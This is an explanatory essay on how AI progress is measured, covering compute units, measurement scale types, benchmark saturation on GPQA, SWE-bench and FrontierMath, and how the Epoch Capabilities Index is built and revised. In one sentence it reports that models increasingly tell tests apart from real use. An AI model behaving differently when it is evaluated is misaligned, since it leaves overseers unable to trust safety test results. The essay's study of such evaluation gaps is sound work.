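# Physical inputs and benchmark scores as long-run measures of AI progress

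## What a long-run measure of AI progress needs

Measures of progress in artificial intelligence track, over years, what AI systems can do or how much computing power and money went into making them. Lawmakers write some of these measures into statutes, companies use others to decide when a new system needs extra safeguards, and forecasters extrapolate nearly all of them. It is harder to make a measure that works for decades than one that compares this month's releases, because the tests, chips and AI systems will change in the meantime.

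### Models, training and tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or generation. Leading models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets the weights by running the program on an example, using an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error in its output, and repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The first and largest stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the result in "post-training", for instance by rewarding good answers.

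Inference is the computation that chips do each time someone uses a finished model, such as running a request for a travel plan through the weights to produce an itinerary. For most of the past decade, the big gains came from larger training runs, so inference mattered little for tracking progress. Now "reasoning systems" work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much computation its user is willing to pay for on each question.

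A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Popular ones cover mathematics, science questions and programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. The model may have that ability, or it may only be good at that sort of problem or have seen the questions during training. Construct validity is the degree to which a test is a good proxy for what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

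### Operations and speed

People often confuse two units of computing, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of work, like kilometres driven, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure speed, like kilometres per hour. The abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either, so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends dropping it.

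The reference page *peak FLOPS* derives the top speed of Nvidia's H100 AI chip from its design. The chip has 528 specialised circuits, each performing 1,024 operations per clock tick, and its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. One H100 at top speed would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand of them would need just under 12 days, and rather longer in practice, because chips do not run at their peak throughout.

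The count depends on conventions. Netlib's *Terms*, a slide of definitions for scientific computing, counts an addition or multiplication as one operation, a division or square root as four and a logarithm as eight. Nvidia doubles the H100's advertised speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them. Two careful people can therefore publish figures for the same chip that differ by a factor of two. That difference matters little over a long record. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly ten-thousandfold since 2020.

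### Inputs, outputs and mixtures

A record over time of the operations, chips or dollars that developers use is an input series, and a record of test scores is an output series. A mixed series holds one side fixed and measures the other. For example, a researcher can pick a benchmark score and record the price of the cheapest model that reaches it each year. Effective compute, another mixed measure, adjusts training compute for better algorithms by estimating how many operations an older method would have needed for the same result.

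A mixed series tracks the dollars or FLOP needed to reach a fixed benchmark score, so nobody has to decide what a single point on the test is worth. But if the test is a poor proxy for ability, the series accurately tracks what it takes to reach a score that has little value. And once every new model reaches the score easily, that amount can keep falling for years without showing what the best models have newly learned to do.

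Epoch AI puts several of these series side by side. It reports growth in training compute, chip sales and computing performance per dollar as a multiple per year or a doubling time, but it reports growth in its capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, only in points per year. The reason has to do with types of scale.

### When "twice as much" means something

The standard account of measurement is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). A British scientific committee had spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and had ended in disagreement about what "measurement" meant. Stevens proposed that measuring is assigning numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules produce different types of scale. The types differ in how their numbers can be transformed without losing the information they carry.

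An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Any other increasing set of numbers would record the same order, so it is meaningless to compare the size of the step from 8 to 9 with that of the step from 9 to 10.

An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so ratios between its values are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. The ratio between these two temperatures is about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 and 86) and about 1.1 in kelvin, which starts from absolute zero. Differences can still be compared, because a rise of 20°C is twice a rise of 10°C on all three scales. Calendar dates also form an interval scale, so the year 2000 is not twice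 the year 1000, but lengths of time can be compared as ratios.

That last comparison requires a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. Length, mass and duration are measured on ratio scales. So are counts of things like eggs, pennies and apples, which Stevens considers the foremost example. Only the choice of unit is arbitrary. Stevens adds that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms. This matters because charts of AI computing power usually have logarithmic axes, and "exponential growth" means multiplication by the same factor in each period.

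Operations are a count, so training runs of 10^26 and 2×10^26 FLOP differ by a factor of two, even when restated in petaflop/s-days (the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP). Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classifies AI measurements by Stevens's scale types. Training time, energy use and the number of weights and other parameters in a model are on ratio scales, while a model's leaderboard rank is ordinal. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score that a statistical model would infer from test results.

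Test scores are also counts. Someone who scores 20% has answered twice as many questions correctly as someone who scores 10%, but may not have twice the ability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, describes two steps that have to hold, from the score to what the test measured and from there to what people care about. Both steps are short for a sprinter, because someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, running speed helps a player, but skill doesn't rise in proportion to it.

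Suppose Ann solves 6 of 10 mathematics problems and Ben solves 4, so her score is one and a half times his. If ten easy problems that both can solve are added, the scores become 16 and 14 out of 20, a ratio of about 1.1. If the ten added problems are instead ones that only Ann can solve, the scores are 16 and 4, a ratio of four. The ratio depends on which problems were chosen, and it changes even though neither of them has learned or forgotten anything.

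Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points there means 60 more problems solved. The jump could reflect a true acceleration in mathematical ability or one new skill that made 60 similar problems solvable, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Ranking models by score is also less reliable than it looks, because one model can do better on the easier problems and worse on the hardest.

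None of this makes compute a measure of ability either. "Twice the FLOP" has an exact meaning, and the meaning is twice the arithmetic.

Statisticians have long objected to this classification. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that people who rely on it ignore decades of developments in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that researchers often get fruitful results from averages that, strictly speaking, an ordinal scale does not permit. The type of scale also depends as much on the method of measurement as on the property measured. Scratching minerals only ranks them by hardness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, later hardness tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, allow ratios.

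AI ability might one day have a better scale, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) is a recent attempt at one. It grades test items by a reference model's estimate of their theoretical complexity. It then tests whether different reference models give ability scales that differ only in their unit, as kelvin and rankine do, and not also in their zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The paper treats this as a side check, not as one of its research questions. Temperature measurement took a long time to get from rough thermometers to an absolute scale, even with the freezing and boiling points of water as convenient fixed points. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) raises the worry that AI and people may have no such points in common, because what is difficult for a person can be quite different from what is difficult for a model.

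### Three tests for a lasting series

A series is **stable** if its unit keeps its meaning, nobody has to revise its old values, and its data will still be obtainable in twenty or thirty years.

The units used to measure AI progress change over time. A floating-point number traditionally takes up 32 bits, but modern chips also work with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and can perform more operations on these simpler numbers. An operation in 2026 may therefore involve fewer bits than one in 2016. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that future AI might do most of its work without floating-point arithmetic. Inflation changes the value of a dollar, so Epoch AI states chip performance per dollar in constant 2025 dollars. A benchmark's questions stay the same, but a score of 80% no longer means what it did once those questions have leaked into training data.

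Revision is mostly a problem for constructed scales. Lewis notes that Epoch AI's index first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 2.7 and now gives it 150, because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. Data on physical quantities are in some ways harder to obtain than benchmark scores. A training run has a definite number of operations, but the developer may keep it secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. But anyone with access to a model can run an old benchmark on it, though this is useful only until scores cluster near the maximum.

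**Interpretability** here means that the reader of a chart can say what a given change amounts to, rather than the usual meaning in AI research, which is understanding a model's inner workings. Lewis contrasts a capability index reaching 300, where it is unclear whether anyone should care, with the question "should I care about unemployment doubling?", which has a fairly obvious answer. Compute does well on half of this test. Everybody can agree on what a doubling of operations is, but hardly anybody can tell from the number alone what the extra operations achieved. Perrier makes the same point about direct measurements of AI systems generally, which can be read off an instrument but whose significance for capability is unclear without further interpretation.

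**Relevance to risk.** A series is relevant to risk if it changes when the probability or severity of harm changes, and ideally only then. Legal thresholds in training compute assume that compute is linked to risk in this way. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a critic who thinks that the relationship shifts over time and that more compute need not bring more risk. In the paper's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer during inference.

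Benchmarks can at least test for dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a result relevant to cyberattacks. But the report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and it adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Even a perfect measure of ability would miss some of the danger, because the danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability, and on whether the developer has published the model's weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

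The quantity that is easiest to measure for decades may not be the one people care about. Operations, chips and dollars have no built-in maximum, and a doubling means the same thing at any point in the record. But people want to know whether AI can do their job or could help someone build a weapon, and the available scales are weakest on those questions. Vaintrob and Lewis both look to economic evidence. Vaintrob finds data on usage, economic impact and investment generally more meaningful than benchmark scores, though slower to arrive and harder to measure. Lewis calls economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary, but he finds that while company revenue and spending have grown roughly exponentially, any effect on employment remains hard to see.

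## Single benchmarks that reach their ceiling

Benchmarks are the most direct way to find out what an AI model can do, but Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, lasted comparatively long. It was finished at the end of 2023, after experts tried each other's questions to make sure that a physicist, for example, would struggle with the chemistry. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks it saturated only in the winter of 2025.

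### How a score stops carrying information

No model can score above 100%, so even a far better model can beat one at 97% by at most three points. Long before scores reach 100%, the remaining differences between models become too small to measure. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are a sample of all the similar questions that could have been written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% on GPQA Diamond, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2 percentage points.

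Two models that score 92% and 94% on a 198-question benchmark are four questions apart. The standard error of the gap between them is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.06)/198), or about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The gap would have to be about 5 points to meet the usual 95% criterion. Because both models answered the same questions, a sharper comparison is possible using only the questions where they disagree, but it doesn't separate them either. Even if the better model got everything right that the other one did, plus four more, two equally good models that disagreed on four questions would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight.

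The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the gap to a perfect score shrinks faster. A model that scores 50% on this test is 14 standard errors below a perfect score. At 90% the gap is fewer than five standard errors, and at 98% it is two.

The ceiling is usually below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. If the key were wrong on 10 of the 198 questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 95%. Nobody knows the ceiling until someone rechecks the questions, which people tend to do only after scores stop rising.

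Questions that leak into training data raise scores, because a model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Leakage can even raise a score above the real ceiling, when a model gives the answer marked correct for a question that has no fair answer.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

The most systematic study of benchmarks reaching their ceiling is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026). They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems attainable. They call it stagnation when the scores bunch together well below that level, because a new kind of model might spread them out again. Akhtar and Reuel's slides of the same title (2026) give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example.

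Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the five models are level, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and 0.02 when it is two. They count a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

To choose benchmarks, they searched 61 documents that major developers had published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only ones with public documentation, clear scoring and an up-to-date leaderboard, and required those from developers' documents to appear in at least five of them. They also searched for highly cited benchmark papers, and added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. The final set had 60 benchmarks, aged between 1 and 114 months. A team of 23 researchers recorded the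 properties of each.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the properties together, however, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

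Most of the precautions that benchmark designers take made no visible difference. Benchmarks with secret questions had saturated about as much as public ones, and those with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice ones. Generating questions from templates made no visible difference either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. Popular benchmarks had saturated more, but citations no longer predicted saturation once the researchers allowed for age. Having experts write or select the questions was the only design choice that seemed to help. Benchmarks made this way were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differed so much in age that the evidence is suggestive at best.

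I would not lean on all of these findings equally.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions secret, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Large tests have an advantage partly because the index divides by a standard error that shrinks as questions are added. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 may have merely stagnated.

The count of 29 also depends on how the study treats the number of questions in a benchmark. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions become 14, and the standard error of a 90% score rises from 2 points to 8. If its five best models ranged from 92% to 94%, its index would be 0.96, but the ordinary formula would give 0.54, a moderate value. When they applied the ordinary formula to the whole set,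 only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although most moved only to a neighbouring one and the ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its "nearly half" figure is less reliable.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a bug report or request that programmers on one of 12 public Python projects have since resolved. The model gets the report and the old code, and its change has to pass hidden tests without breaking anything that worked before. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and in August 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon quoted scores on it in most announcements of new models.

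Then progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) attributed this mostly to faults in the benchmark's tasks rather than limits in the models' skill. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

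The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. For one such task, the programmers had originally fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three although the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

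These 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no fair solution can pass them and the other tasks are sound, the real ceiling is about 84%, and the best models had nearly reached it.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks of this kind that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so once when given only the task's identification code.

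A higher score near the top could therefore come from better programming or from better recall, and the score does not show which. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

That benchmark lasted less than a year. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use it. A model can score 80% despite this partly because some faults help it. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the main problem was tests too lax to catch an incomplete solution. Broken tasks can therefore inflate a score as well as cap it, and nobody can tell which effect is larger without an audit.

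### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, began with 50 research-level problems. The hardest can take a specialist several days. Epoch AI published two of the problems as samples, but most are secret, and a program checks the answers, so Tier 4 should have been much better protected than SWE-bench.

FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%, and was saturated 14 months later. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 secret problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, models had between them solved 20 of the 48 at least once. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.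 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of those 48 problems with their solutions, but there is little evidence in the scores that this access inflated its results. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference.

The errors are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a long record. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in January 2026 the grading program was found to have marked correct answers to one problem as wrong, and another problem was found to be badly stated. In May, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version from June, repaired 12 problems and dropped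 7.

Errors affected 19 of the original 50 problems. If each error made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the old version. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from two different tests with the same name. The progress was real and very fast, but the two scores should not be plotted on one line without a note that the test changed.

The errors also cast doubt on an earlier finding. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for todays models* pooled the available runs and estimated that the models' combined total would level off below 70%. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had failed to solve, and it solved none of them. This looked like a limit of the models at the time, but fatal errors in about a third of the problems were probably part of the cause.

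### What a worn-out benchmark is still good for

Benchmarks are still useful. A high score on GPQA Diamond, unlike a count of operations, supports a definite claim about what a model can do. Burnham states this claim narrowly in an Epoch AI podcast, saying that such a model can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions and that how much this helps a working scientist is a separate question.

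Whether ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, has reached its ceiling depends on which test conditions count, so any claim that it has should state them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that the same model scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard set-up.

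Old results also remain valid as records. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong secondary-school students. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Each test helped distinguish between models for a few years, and the next began to do so at about the time the last one stopped. Epoch AI uses such overlaps to combine old and new tests into one scale.

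Saturated benchmarks need replacing, and new ones are getting more expensive. Burnham thinks their cost should be compared with AI companies' revenue, which has also been growing. His colleague Tom Adamczewski adds that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable. Burnham sees some use even in a test that models can already pass when it is released, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. He advises trying out a few sample tasks before spending six months on the rest.

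In Adamczewski's benchmark MirrorCode, a model gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to rebuild the program from scratch. The difficulty is adjustable, from ten-line utilities to systems with tens of millions of lines of code. He meant the benchmark to be very hard, yet models could do many of the early tasks before its release, including one that he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

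He also has more doubts than Burnham about what high scores mean. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models got half of them right. Burnham replies that people expected too much of the test, but that the huge investment in AI since then suggests they were right to think it mattered.

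Their argument is a convincing reason to keep building benchmarks, but a weaker reason to expect any one of them to last for decades. It also leaves regulators with a problem. Akhtar and Reuel point out that a fixed list of benchmarks in a law may become obsolete faster than officials can update it, which matters most for tests of dangerous abilities.

### Tests made of unsolved problems

Designers can make a benchmark much harder by using questions that nobody has answered. No solution exists to leak, and a success is valuable in itself, but the answers are hard to mark.

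FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched as a pilot in January 2026, uses problems whose solution would be an object, such as a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them. Human Progress' *First AI solution on FrontierMath* quotes Epoch AI's later announcement of the first success, on a 2019 conjecture that its authors had tried several times to prove. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the weaknesses of this approach. Most open problems don't fit the format because they ask for a general proof. Some of the objects may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable for that reason. That would put the test's ceiling at an unknown point between 60% and 90%.

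One proposed alternative is a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. A model can solve a conjecture by proving or disproving it, so false conjectures are no obstacle. It must write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. The benchmark therefore also accounts for failures and cost, which news of AI solving famous problems usually leaves out.

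In the first trial, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or 2 of the 68, and four other models scored zero. Scores near zero distinguish models as poorly as scores near the ceiling. Two successes against none could easily be luck, and the four models at zero may differ a great deal in ability. A low score is also ambiguous because a model may find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean.

All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them at once when OpenAI released over 700 proofs that month. Not all of these solutions came from benchmark runs, and most do not count towards any model's score, but the published proofs may enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop the solved conjectures and compare models on the rest. This keeps comparisons between models fair but is less helpful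 for tracking progress over time. The problems solved first are probably the easier ones, so a model in 2028 would face a smaller and harder test than GPT-6 Astra did.

The problems are not fully independent either. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom would be surprised if one insight settled all seven, but that is possible and would raise the score by 10 points.

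Tests of this kind raise the ceiling without removing it, because an AI can solve at most 68 problems from a list of 68, however hard they are. Counting the open problems AI has solved would avoid this limit, since mathematicians keep posing new ones, but it would give an obscure puzzle the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved on 20 November 2026. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, runs into this difficulty when he tries to measure the recent progress, and starts by looking for a way to rate each problem's importance.

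## Many benchmarks joined into one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines several dozen benchmarks, from GSM8K to FrontierMath, into one scale of general capability, so models from 2023 and 2026 can be compared even if they never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employed two of its authors, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights.

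### From scores to capabilities

The index borrows from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who sat exams of different difficulty. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score to expect from a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

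The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, because σ(0) = 1/2. The curve flattens towards 100% well above that level and towards 0% well below it.

Rearranging the formula as α(C − D) = ln(score/(1 − score)) converts a score into a distance. If the slope α is 1, a model that scores 88% is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it, so the two models are about 3 units apart.

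The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models of similar strength, but only over a narrow range. Its scores go from 20% to 80% within about 13 points of ECI, compared with about 35 for WeirdML.

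Overlapping tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy test and a new model scores 88% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The two results can be compared once a third model takes both tests. If it scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, it is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3 units harder. The old model is 1 unit below the easy test and the new model is 2 units above the hard one, so they are 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 units apart. Neither test could have measured that gap by itself, because the new model would have scored about 99% on the easy test and the old one about 2% on the hard test.

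Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a single linking model is not enough. Ho and colleagues had to estimate 255 capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. A computer adjusted all the estimates together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores were as small as possible. The method used no release dates or figures for training compute, so the steady rise in estimated capability was not built in as an assumption.

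### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The formula uses capability and difficulty only through their difference, C − D. Predictions therefore stay the same if 100 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all multiplied by 10 and the slopes are divided by 10. Because the predictions don't determine the scale's zero or unit, someone has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 20-point gap between the two models serves only as a reference for comparing other gaps. Epoch AI says absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own, but that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also says it may revisit the two fixed points.

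### How far the values move

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result can change the value of a model that nobody has retested. In the example with three models, a fourth might take both tests and score 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Its results would imply that the hard test is only 2 units harder. The fit would then put the difference between 2 and 3 units, and the new model among the original three would lose part of a unit.

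Converting the 2025 paper's values into ECI points shows how large such shifts have been. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in the paper and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a difference of 0.84 on the paper's scale equals 20 ECI points. The last column comes from a list Epoch AI published in 2026, after many more models had been added to the data.

| Model | Paper's value (2025) | Converted to ECI points | ECI in the 2026 list |
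|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The paper's table includes 15 models besides the two fixed points. Their median shift is 0.7 points and the largest is 2.3. A few models with similar scores swapped places, such as o1-mini and GPT-4.5. This is a good result but not a demanding test, because most of the underlying scores had probably not changed.

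Epoch AI has also changed how it scores models. It used to score a model's different settings separately, as the website Aigazine reported, but now takes each model's best score on each benchmark. A model's ECI can therefore combine results from settings that nobody would use together.

Errors in benchmarks also lead to revisions. When a test has a known error rate, Epoch AI rescales its scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100% (*Included benchmarks*). It puts the error rate for the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so a raw score of 30% now counts as 50%. This is the right correction, but it means an audit in 2026 changed the data for models from 2025.

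The largest change came on 4 November 2026, when Epoch AI replaced the statistical method (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The old method found the single set of values that best fit the scores. The new Bayesian method calculates how probable each possible set of values is, given the scores. Every model now gets an average and a range that has a 90% probability of containing its capability. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) justify the switch on the grounds that it gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

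The new method's estimates depend on an arbitrary choice about perfect scores. The method models the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters a perfect score as 99.9%. In a beta distribution, a score affects the estimate through ln(score/(1 − score)), which is 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%, and nothing in the data favours either value. Tim H (2026) pointed out the problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, two weeks after the switch. It probably matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

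Comparisons of ECI scores across November 2026 therefore need care. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in the issue of 11 November. Some of the 8-point difference may come from the new statistics rather than the new model.

### Models that outrun the tests

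Epoch AI points out that the ECI has no maximum, but the tests behind it still stop at 100%. With the slopes and difficulty given above, a model with an ECI of 170 should score 99.4% on ARC-AGI and a model at 180 should score 99.9%, a difference of only half a percentage point. Their scores on WeirdML would still differ clearly, at 88% and 94%, because its slope is gentler.

If a model scored close to 100% on every benchmark, the data would show that its capability was high but not how high. Epoch AI now gives an ECI only to models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so such a model would have no ECI until somebody built harder benchmarks. The earlier rule required four scores of any size.

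New benchmarks take time to become useful. When a benchmark is very hard, most models score near zero, on the flat part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties fits the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, the first models to do fairly well on such a benchmark get index scores that are too high, and those scores fall somewhat when more results arrive.

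The published ranges are widest for the highest-scoring models, where people most want precision. In the 2026 list, from before the switch, the 90% range is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 and over 6 for Claude Fable 5. Part of the difference is because GPT-5.1 is close to one of the fixed points, which have no uncertainty by definition. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, but their ranges overlap almost completely.

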